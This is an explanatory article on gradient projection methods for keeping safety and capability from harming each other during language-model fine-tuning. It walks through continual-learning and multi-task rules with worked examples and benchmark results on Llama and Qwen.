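# Gradient projection for keeping capabilities and safety apart during language model training

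## What problem is gradient projection meant to solve in alignment training?

Gradient projection trains a neural network on one objective while limiting the damage to another. Before each update to the network's weights, it removes the part of the update that lies along directions the other objective depends on. The idea comes from continual learning, which studies networks that learn one task after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. In language models, the two objectives are usually safety, which in most experiments means refusing harmful requests, and capability, which covers mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Researchers use projection to protect capability while a model learns to refuse, and to protect refusals while a model learns a new task.

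### Losses, gradients and updates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss measures how badly the model does on some data. The usual loss is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should have produced. The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The step is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the weights, g is the gradient and η is a small number called the learning rate. An update is the resulting change to the weights, over one step or a whole training run.

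Supervised fine-tuning repeats such steps on example answers. If the examples pair harmful questions with refusals, the model learns to refuse. Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then reinforcement learning that trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. All these methods produce a gradient at every step, so projection can work with any of them.

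Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights unchanged. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million parameters in W.

### Safety at the cost of skill

The loss of general capability caused by alignment training is called the "alignment tax", or the "safety tax" when the training is specifically for safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues used the term for the effect of preference training on their own models, which did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation.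 *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus the score after.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers), on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short stock thought and a refusal. The share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. When they trained on refusals with long chains of thought instead, accuracy dropped only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

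In ordinary chat models, safety training reduces capabilities less evenly, so an average over benchmarks can hide a severe loss in one skill. Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied DPO with 10,000 safety examples to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67.3 to 41.2, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, fell from 71.1 to 66.2. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score by about one point and slightly raised the score on a graduate-level science test.

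Not every safety method makes a model less capable. *QA-LIGN* (2025), which scores a model's answers against separate questions about principles, raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 4.09% over the untreated baseline. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

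The choice of training text also matters. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the tax to training on fixed answers, even ones the model wrote beforehand, instead of answers it samples during training. Switching to fresh samples gave them a better balance of safety and reasoning on five models, without projection. This explanation can overlap with gradient interference, since badly matched text may well produce gradients that hurt reasoning. The remedies differ because projection edits the gradient the data produces instead of changing the data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who advocate projection, present gradient interference as one of several sources of the tax, alongside data curation and refusal calibration.

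### Skill at the cost of safety

The opposite damage occurs when fine-tuning a model for a particular job weakens its existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on popular, benign instruction datasets weakened safety, though less. This is awkward for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because they host models trained on data their customers supply.

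In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a customer's dataset is mostly innocent but contains some harmful examples. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, and varied the share that was harmful. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe responses to 34.9% of harmful test prompts when 5% of the training examples were harmful, and to 53.8% when 25% were. Accuracy on the labelling task stayed at about 94% throughout, so a developer who checked only the task would not have noticed the unsafe responses.

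Harmless data can do worse than that. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, was 0% on their benchmark. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, and the rate rose to 85.7%. The model also lost knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 66.5 to 52.5. When they trained a LoRA adapter instead, the attack success rate was only 24.5% after 100 examples but 58.8% after 5,000, so restricting the size and rank of the update helped less as training went on.

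*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) frames the goal as constrained optimisation, in which the model should improve on the new task while keeping its existing behaviour on harmful prompts. Safety training can be framed the same way, with the model becoming safer while keeping its capabilities. Gradient projection is one way to impose the constraint, and it needs a measure of when a step towards one objective is a step away from the other.

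### What projection does to a step

That measure is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A small update Δ changes a loss with gradient g by approximately g · Δ. This approximation is "first-order", meaning it ignores the loss's curvature, whose contribution shrinks with the square of the step size.

Let s be the gradient of the safety loss and c the gradient of the capability loss. A step down the safety gradient, −ηs with step size η, changes the capability loss by about −η(c · s). If the dot product is positive, the step helps both objectives. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the capability loss doesn't change to first order. If it is negative, the capability loss rises, which is called gradient conflict. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) derives the same expression, −η times the dot product, for the reasoning performance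 a model loses in one step of safety training.

A model with only two weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose s = (2, 1) and c = (−1, 1). Their dot product is (2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −1, so a step of size η down the safety gradient raises the capability loss by η. The same step lowers the safety loss by η(s · s) = 5η. Orthogonal projection subtracts from s its component along c:

s′ = s − [(s · c) / (c · c)] c = (2, 1) + ½(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

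The dot product of (1.5, 1.5) with (−1, 1) is zero, so a step along the projected gradient leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order. The step lowers the safety loss by 4.5η, a tenth less than the unprojected step.

That tenth is the square of the cosine of the angle between s and c, and the rule holds in any number of dimensions. When the two gradients are nearly at right angles, projection removes almost nothing. When they point in exactly opposite directions, projection leaves nothing, because the only way to improve one objective is to harm the other. Projection can therefore prevent only incidental damage, where improving one objective doesn't require harming the other.

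It is unclear how much damage comes from gradient conflict. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful training data, and fine-tuned on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate reached 54.2%, against 83.0% for 100 random examples. Conflict made the collapse worse, but a model that had refused everything still became vulnerable without much of it. The ranking reflects gradients at only one point, and gradients that start out compatible can come into conflict as the weights change, so the result does not rule out a role for conflict later in training.

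Developers already had two remedies, penalties and replay. A penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the model departs from its starting point, which discourages all movement, including useful changes. Replay mixes data for the old skill into training on the new objective. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced their regressions by mixing in updates on pretraining text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues call both methods soft constraints because a strong enough safety gradient can still override them. Projection removes particular directions from the training step and leaves the others unchanged.

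### Where the protected directions come from

A capability as broad as "mathematics" has no single gradient, so most methods protect a subspace, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen ones. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, projection replaces a gradient g with g − UUᵀg. In the two-weight example, protecting a second independent direction would leave no permitted movement. A model with billions of weights has many more directions to move in, but each additional protected direction can still remove part of the step. The choice of directions therefore matters, and researchers draw them from three sources.

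Loss gradients are the most direct way to identify which updates would affect a model's general skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute these gradients on small sets of reference data for those skills, then remove the component of each safety gradient that lies in their span. This protects the loss on the reference data to first order, but it protects the broader skills only to the extent that the data represents them.

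Another method protects a model's capabilities using activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. If the columns of a matrix K are the inputs a layer receives on the reference data, and W is the layer's weight matrix, then the layer's outputs are WK. Any weight change Δ with ΔK = 0 leaves those outputs unchanged, because (W + Δ)K = WK. The set of all such changes is called the null space. For example, if a layer has two inputs and one output, and every reference input is a multiple of (1, 1), then changing the two weights by (0.3, −0.3) alters no reference output, though it does alter the output for the input (1, 0). In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) project each safety gradient into the null space of activations from general tasks. They also drop the usual penalty for departing from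 the starting model, because they argue that it pulls the weights back towards a less safe state.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference as the directions that matter for safety, which requires no reference data. Here projection keeps the component of an update along these directions and discards the rest. The premise is harder to justify than in the other two cases, because the difference includes everything that changed between the two models, conversational habits as well as refusals. *CSULoRA* (2026) gets its directions the same way but scales down the components outside them rather than removing them entirely.

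Methods also differ in when they project. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) contrasts Safe LoRA, which projects a finished adapter once, with AsFT, which holds the update close to the safety directions at every training step. A single projection at the end can be applied to an adapter that somebody else has trained. But that adapter learned its task with every direction available, and it can't adjust when the projection removes some of them after training. Projecting at every step lets the adapter learn some of the task using the remaining directions, but it requires access to the training process and extra computation throughout the run.

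## Which projection rules exist, and what does each one guarantee?

Safety researchers took most of their projection rules from continual learning, where data for earlier tasks is often no longer available, and from multi-task learning, where a network trains on several tasks at once and projection keeps one task's gradient from undoing another's progress. In the formulas below, g is the gradient of the loss that training should reduce, and p is the gradient of a loss that it should not increase.

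### The closest harmless step

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which stores some examples from each earlier task. While the network learns a new task, the loss on each earlier task's examples may fall but must not rise. At every step, GEM computes one gradient per earlier task and requires the update to have a dot product of at least zero with each of them. This test assumes that the losses are nearly linear over a single step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks well.

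With only one protected gradient, the rule has a short derivation. The harmless updates are the vectors z with z · p ≥ 0, which fill the half of the weight space on one side of a plane perpendicular to p. Among them, the rule picks the one closest to the original gradient:

minimise ½‖z − g‖² subject to z · p ≥ 0

If g · p is zero or positive, g is already harmless and z = g. If g · p is negative, the closest harmless vector lies on the plane itself, where z · p = 0. The shortest path from g to that plane runs parallel to p, so z = g + αp for some positive number α. Substituting this into z · p = 0 gives α = −(g · p) / (p · p), and therefore

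z = g − [(g · p) / (p · p)] p

This is the orthogonal projection from the two-weight example, applied only when the gradients conflict. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula. Its rule, A-GEM (averaged GEM), computes p on a random batch of stored examples pooled from all earlier tasks, so it has only one constraint. GEM has one constraint for each earlier task, and its solution is g + v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …, where no v is negative. Finding the v's requires solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. The program is small, with one variable per earlier task, but GEM also has to compute every earlier task's gradient at every step.

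Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two rules on long sequences of image-recognition tasks, using handwritten digits with shuffled pixels (Permuted MNIST) and photographs split into groups of classes (Split CIFAR). They reported accuracy averaged over all tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Permuted MNIST accuracy | Training time | Split CIFAR accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
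| No protection | 47.9% | 186 s | 42.9% | 105 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 3,442 s | 61.2% | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 477 s | 62.3% | 449 s |
| All tasks trained together | 95.3% | – | 68.3% | – |

A-GEM was seven to twelve times as fast as GEM at about the same accuracy, but its guarantee is weaker because a step that agrees with the average gradient can still harm one task. Suppose a model's mathematics gradient is (1, 0), its coding gradient is (0, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 2). The average of the two skill gradients is (0.5, 0.5), which has a dot product of +0.5 with the safety gradient, so A-GEM does not change the step and the mathematics loss rises. GEM would change the step to (0, 2), which does not affect mathematics.

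In experiments, GEM's stricter guarantee helped on the stored examples but hardly at all on new ones. When Chaudhry and colleagues tested both methods on Split CIFAR, the largest accuracy loss on any single task was 5 percentage points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM on the stored examples. On test images, it was 14 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM.

### Projection as a changing loss weight

The formula z = g + αp has a second reading. If L is the loss in training and P is the protected loss, then g + αp is the gradient of L + αP, with α held fixed for that step. Projecting away from a gradient is the same as adding a multiple of it. In the running example, the safety gradient (2, 1) conflicts with the capability gradient (−1, 1), and

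(1.5, 1.5) = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1)

Mixing capability data into safety training with a weight of 0.5 would have produced the same step. With a weight of 0.25, the step would be (1.75, 1.25), which raises the capability loss by 0.5η. With a weight of 1, it would be (1, 2), which lowers the capability loss by η but lowers the safety loss by only 4η, compared with 4.5η after projection. The projection rule computes the smallest weight at which the capability loss doesn't rise, and recomputes it at every step as the gradients change.

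*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) also reduces A-GEM to a choice of weights on the new-task loss and the replay loss. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) does the same for PCGrad, a multi-task rule described below, when it is applied to unlearning. Unlearning trains a model to remove chosen knowledge and tries to keep the rest. If f and r are the gradients of the losses on the text to forget and the text to retain, PCGrad gives retaining a weight of 1 + (f · r) / (r · r) relative to forgetting. Unlearning raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss, so the two aims conflict when f · r is positive, and the weight on retaining then rises above 1.

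Under plain gradient descent, then, a suitable loss weight can produce any step that projecting away from one gradient can. (Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step, complicate this.) Projection sets the loss weight automatically, but how much that helps depends on how well a tuned constant works. Since the automatic weight is α = −(g · p) / (p · p), making p ten times shorter makes α ten times larger and leaves the projected step unchanged. The rule therefore responds only to the direction of the protected gradient. When a model already does well on its reference data, p may be short and consist mostly of sampling noise, and projection gives that noise as much influence as a steep, reliable gradient.

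GEM and A-GEM also prevent harm without guaranteeing improvement. When a loss conflicts with the update, they choose a weight that makes the first-order change in that loss exactly zero, whereas ordinary replay can reduce it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found it useful to add a small constant to GEM's weights, which biased the updates towards improving the old tasks.

### Projection without waiting for a conflict

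Conditional projection, as in GEM and A-GEM, acts only when the dot product is negative. Unconditional projection removes the component along the protected directions whatever its sign. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, proposed an unconditional rule called OGD. After each task, they compute the gradient of the network's output for a sample of examples, 200 per task in their experiments. The output here is the logit of the correct class, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. They turn these gradients into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … by the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each new vector its components along the earlier ones. During later tasks, every gradient loses its component along each stored direction:

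z = g − [(g · v₁) / (v₁ · v₁)] v₁ − [(g · v₂) / (v₂ · v₂)] v₂ − …

Without Gram–Schmidt, this sum would subtract the part that two overlapping gradients share more than once.

OGD fully protects the examples the network has learned because it uses gradients of the outputs rather than the loss. The loss gradient on an example is the output gradient multiplied by the network's current error, so it is nearly zero for examples the network gets right. An averaged loss gradient like A-GEM's therefore mostly reflects the examples the network still gets wrong, although the ones it gets right are the ones it could forget.

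OGD guarantees that a sufficiently small step leaves the protected outputs unchanged and doesn't raise the new task's loss. The loss doesn't rise because g · z = ‖z‖², which is never negative. But if g lies entirely within the protected directions, z is zero and the network learns nothing from that step. The guarantee for the protected outputs also requires the stored gradients to stay accurate, and OGD computes them at the weights the network had when it finished the old task. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation of very wide networks in which output gradients stay constant throughout training. In real networks, these gradients change. After five Permuted MNIST tasks, Farajtabar and colleagues measured 79.5% accuracy on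 the first task with OGD, against 60.6% with no protection, 85.5% with A-GEM and 93.2% with training on all the tasks together.

OGD does not need to keep any old data, which helps with privacy, but its storage grows quickly. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), storing N gradients for a network with d weights takes memory proportional to N × d, and the number of multiplications per update grows at a similar rate. For a language model with 8 billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.6 trillion numbers.

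*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) avoids this cost with a rule called GPM, which stores directions in each layer's inputs instead of directions in the whole weight space. For a single example, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of an error column and the layer's input written as a row, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of the input. Protecting the inputs is therefore enough. After each task, GPM collects the inputs that each layer received and applies a singular value decomposition, which finds the few perpendicular directions that account for most of their variation. If those directions are the columns of M and G is the gradient of the layer's weight matrix, the projected gradient is

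G − G M Mᵀ

The layer from the previous section has two inputs, one output and reference inputs that are all multiples of (1, 1). A gradient of (0.6, 0) has the component (0.3, 0.3) along that direction, and removing it leaves (0.3, −0.3), the harmless weight change given there. According to *LW2G* (2024), the network forgets nothing of the old task if every update is orthogonal to that task's feature space. For a single layer, such an update leaves the outputs on the reference inputs unchanged at any step size, because the layer's output depends linearly on its weights. The same holds across the whole network if GPM protects every layer, since each layer then passes the same values on to the next. However, M keeps only the leading directions, so inputs with components outside them can still produce different outputs.

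For a layer with 4,096 inputs, M has at most 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, however many examples went into it. But M fills up as directions are added. *SOUL* (2024), which applies GPM to network intrusion detection, adds new directions after each task, leaving less room for later ones.

### What unconditional projection throws away

Suppose the safety gradient is (2, 1) as before, but the capability gradient is (1, 1), so the two agree. An ordinary step lowers the safety loss by 5η and the capability loss by 3η. Unconditional projection subtracts 1.5 × (1, 1) and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the safety loss by only 0.5η and doesn't lower the capability loss at all. This is equivalent to giving the capability loss a weight of −1.5. A conditional rule would leave the ordinary step unchanged.

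*Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) compares the two kinds of step in general, by their effect on the sum of the old and new losses. To first order, the plain step lowers the sum more than the projected step does whenever the new task's gradient points partly in the same direction as the old one. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) describes two practical consequences: methods of this family make poor use of old knowledge on new tasks, and they leave the network less able to learn. To fix this, it proposes allowing updates that are not strictly perpendicular to the protected directions.

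Unconditional projection still has good arguments for it. A sign test suits a loss, which should go down, but OGD protects outputs, and changing an output in either direction departs from what the network learned. The directions GPM finds have no meaningful sign. A sign test also needs a fresh protected gradient at every step, which requires the old data or a substitute. Finally, the sign can be misleading. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) takes prompts (short trainable inputs) learned for earlier tasks and updates those that new data should improve. Even for these prompts, unprojected updates had noisy and inconsistent effects on the old tasks, so the method always removes each update's component along the protected subspace.

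The same choice appears throughout the safety literature. Sun, Zhang and colleagues project safety gradients unconditionally, so their method also removes movement that would have improved the protected capabilities.

### One-sided and symmetric rules

All the rules so far change only the gradient of the new objective and use the old objective as a constraint, which suits a developer who has decided that one of the two must not get worse. Multi-task learning usually has no such priority, so *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a symmetric rule, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients). When two gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each one away from the original version of the other and adds the results. When they don't, it leaves both unchanged. PCGrad stores nothing between steps, but every step needs data for both tasks.

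In the running example, PCGrad turns the safety gradient (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5) and the capability gradient (−1, 1) into (−0.6, 1.2). The sum is (0.9, 2.7), which lowers the safety loss by 4.5η and the capability loss by 1.8η. Adding the two original gradients gives (1, 2), which lowers them by 4η and η. PCGrad reduces both losses more, but its update is also 27% longer. Per unit of length, the plain sum lowers the total loss slightly faster, because the gradient of the total is always the steepest direction. The PCGrad update is again a weighted sum of the original gradients, with a weight of 1.2 on safety and 1.5 on capability. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the losses at each step, by random factors when there are more than two tasks.

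Any advantage over the plain sum must then come from steps large enough for curvature to matter. Yu and colleagues give sufficient conditions for one PCGrad step to reach a lower total loss than one plain step: the gradients conflict strongly and differ in length, the total loss curves sharply, and the step is large. Under these conditions the longer gradient dominates the sum, and the plain step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than the gradients alone would suggest.

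Recent work on language models uses both kinds of rule. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which tunes language-model agents, applies the symmetric rule to two components of its training objective, but cautions that the local geometry does not guarantee steady improvement when steps are finite and gradients are noisy. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) projects only the forget gradient, to prioritize retention. It also tests for conflict separately in each module, because a single test on the whole gradient sums the dot products from all modules, and agreement in one module can mask a conflict in another.

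### Where PCGrad stops

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two convex (bowl-shaped) losses if the gradient of the total loss doesn't change too abruptly and the steps are small enough. It converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the second case, projection removes both gradients entirely, so training stops even if the total loss could still fall.

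A network with a single weight x shows how far from the minimum PCGrad can stop. Let the two losses be x² and 2(x − 1)². Their sum is smallest at x = 2/3, where it is about 0.67. For any x between 0 and 1, the gradients have opposite signs, so with only one weight they are exactly opposite and PCGrad cancels both. Starting from x = −1 with small steps, PCGrad moves right until it just passes 0 and stays there, with a total loss of about 2. Every point between 0 and 1 is Pareto optimal, which means that no change can lower one loss without raising the other. PCGrad stops at the first of these acceptable compromises it reaches. Yu and colleagues reply that gradients from random batches are almost never exactly opposite in practice. Training then doesn't stop completely, but PCGrad still gives no control over which compromise training approaches.

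Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed their rule, CAGrad, to fix this. They start from the average of all the task gradients, g₀, and search a ball around it for the update d that does most for the task that would benefit least:

maximise the smallest of d · g₁, d · g₂, … subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ ρ‖g₀‖

The number ρ sets the size of the ball. In the running example, g₀ is (0.5, 1), which lowers the safety loss by 2η and the capability loss by 0.5η. With ρ = 0.5, CAGrad moves to about (0.11, 1.40), which lowers the safety loss by 1.6η and the capability loss by 1.3η. Like PCGrad, CAGrad stores nothing between steps, but at each step it needs every task's gradient and has to solve a small optimisation problem. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (Bohn et al., 2024) builds on PCGrad instead, partly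 because of this extra computation.

CAGrad's guarantee depends on ρ. For ρ below 1, with smooth losses and small steps, Liu and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary gradient descent does. Individual losses can still rise along the way, because a small ball may contain no update that is harmless to every task. For ρ of 1 or more, the ball contains the zero update, which harms no task, so the best update in the ball can't conflict with any task either. However, training may then stop at any Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero.

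### Three or more objectives

PCGrad's protection holds for two objectives, but not for the four a developer has when protecting mathematics, coding and factual knowledge separately during safety training. With several tasks, PCGrad takes each gradient in turn and checks it against the others one at a time, in random order, projecting it away from each one it conflicts with. A later projection can undo an earlier one, and PCGrad makes only one pass, so it doesn't go back to fix the restored conflict.

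*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) gives a counterexample for PCGrad with the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The first two are perpendicular, so projection changes neither when PCGrad compares them. Projecting (1, 0) away from the third gives (0.8, −0.4), which conflicts with (0, 1). If PCGrad has already checked that pair, it doesn't check again. Depending on the order of the checks, its final update is (0.4, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2), (0.4, −0.2) or (0.8, −0.2), and each of these raises at least one of the losses. Only a zero update would raise none of them, so one might object that the example sets an impossible standard.

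Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, answer that objection with the gradients (1, √3, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1) and (1, −√3, 0.1). The direction (0, 0, 1) has a positive dot product with all three, so there is a step that helps every objective. Taking the gradients in order and averaging the results, PCGrad gives about (0, −0.28, 0.22). Its dot product with the first gradient is −0.47, so a small step in that direction hurts the first objective.

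Several rules avoid the problem. GEM's quadratic program imposes all its constraints at once. Removing every component in the span of the protected gradients also works for any number of them, with the drawback described above. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating PCGrad's passes until no conflict remains. Quinton and Rey's own rule, UPGrad, projects each gradient directly onto the set of updates that conflict with none of the objectives, then averages the results. For two objectives, it gives the same direction as PCGrad. Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad converges to a Pareto-optimal set of losses for any number of smooth convex losses, under some further technical conditions.

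Hu and colleagues show that if every update is a weighted average of the objectives' gradients and conflicts with none of them, training on smooth losses approaches a Pareto-stationary point, even when the losses aren't convex. Avoiding conflict isn't necessary for convergence, since the plain average of the gradients also converges, even though it can conflict with individual objectives.

It is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the trained network. Quinton and Rey trained small image classifiers on batches of 32 examples, treating each example's loss as a separate objective. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, PCGrad reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for UPGrad and 69.6% for the plain average. MGDA and Nash-MTL, two other rules whose updates never conflict with any objective, reached only 41.7% and 39.7%.

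## Can safety training avoid the gradients of general skills?

Sun, Zhang and colleagues apply unconditional projection to safety training in OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment). Like A-GEM, OGPSA protects loss gradients, but it keeps one gradient per skill instead of a single average. It removes any component within the span of those gradients from every safety gradient.

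### How OGPSA works

The developer first picks a small reference dataset for each skill to protect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers to general requests, to stand for helpfulness. Another 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones, stand for truthfulness. Each dataset has its own loss, called a reference loss. Training then repeats four operations:

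1. Every K steps, draw a small batch from each reference dataset and compute the gradient of its loss at the current weights.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, u₁, u₂ and so on, by the Gram–Schmidt procedure. If almost nothing of a gradient is left after subtracting its components along the earlier directions, discard it.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient s and subtract its components along the stored directions: s′ = s − (s · u₁)u₁ − (s · u₂)u₂.
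4. Move the weights a short distance along −s′.

Suppose a model has three weights, a helpfulness gradient of (3, 0, 0), a truthfulness gradient of (3, 4, 0) and a safety gradient of (2, 1, 2). Dividing the helpfulness gradient by its length gives u₁ = (1, 0, 0). The truthfulness gradient has a component of 3 along u₁, and subtracting it leaves (0, 4, 0), so u₂ = (0, 1, 0). Removing the safety gradient's components along u₁ and u₂, which are 2 and 1, leaves (0, 0, 2), which is perpendicular to both reference gradients. With a small learning rate η, a step against this projected gradient lowers the safety loss by about 4η, compared with about 9η for the unprojected step.

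In a model with 8 billion weights, each direction OGPSA stores has 8 billion entries, so two directions contain twice as many numbers as the model. OGPSA stores far fewer numbers than OGD would, but it protects only two directions out of 8 billion.

### The steepest-descent proof

Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that −s′ lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves every reference loss unchanged to first order. The vector s is the sum of p, which lies in the span of the reference gradients, and s′, which is perpendicular to that span. Any permitted direction v of length one is perpendicular to every reference gradient and therefore to p, so s · v = s′ · v. The dot product of two vectors can't be lower than minus the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so s′ · v is at least −‖s′‖. The direction v = −s′/‖s′‖ reaches that limit, so no permitted direction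 is steeper.

The proof requires reference losses to stay the same, so OGPSA, like OGD, gives up steps that would lower them. OGPSA also preserves these losses only on the reference batch and only at the weights where it computed the gradients. Sun, Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee scores on other tests of the same skills.

### Results on Qwen and Llama

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals, and for DPO the rejected answer was the most unsafe one in the original data. With a batch size of 128, SFT took about 235 steps and DPO about 78. They refreshed the protected directions every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO, or about 8 and 16 times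 in total.

Four of the ten benchmarks test safety. XSTest, WildChat and Stereotype measure the share of harmful or toxic prompts that the model refuses, and StrongReject measures its resistance to harmful requests rewritten by two jailbreak methods. The other six are SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU, IFEval, HHH (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and AdvGLUE (language tasks with deliberately misleading wording). Higher scores are better on all ten. Qwen's scores were as follows.

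| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | SFT + OGPSA | DPO | DPO + OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.50 | 87.00 | 87.50 | 87.00 | 94.50 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 | 41.40 | 49.40 |
| Stereotype | 96.74 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.47 | 99.23 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 | 63.60 | 72.64 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | 1.57 | 3.35 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 34.68 | 31.31 | 34.51 |
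| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 | 73.43 | 72.79 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | 63.22 | 63.40 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.34 | 89.97 | 87.52 | 90.68 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 | 74.60 | 74.05 |

SFT lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 7.0 points, and projection prevented 5.7 points of that drop. However, projection also lowered the model's scores by 3.1 points on StrongReject and 6.6 on WildChat. It did not help on AdvGLUE, where the score fell by about eight points with or without it.

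DPO barely hurt Qwen's instruction following, so projection had little damage to prevent. It instead raised the StrongReject score by 9 points and the WildChat score by 8. The theory does not predict these increases, because for the same step size, a projected step lowers the safety loss more slowly than an unprojected one. Perhaps the projected updates generalise better to new prompts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report no error bars, so random variation between runs may also explain part of the difference.

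Llama lost much more under DPO. IFEval ended at 63.77 with projection and 41.22 without it. AdvGLUE ended at 33.17 without projection and 49.59 with it, slightly above the original 46.30. But projection also lowered the final StrongReject score from 97.66 to 85.89. SFT followed by DPO showed a similar trade-off. Projection raised the final IFEval score from 43.25 to 57.67, but lowered WildChat from 59.40 to 45.80 and StrongReject from 99.87 to 94.48.

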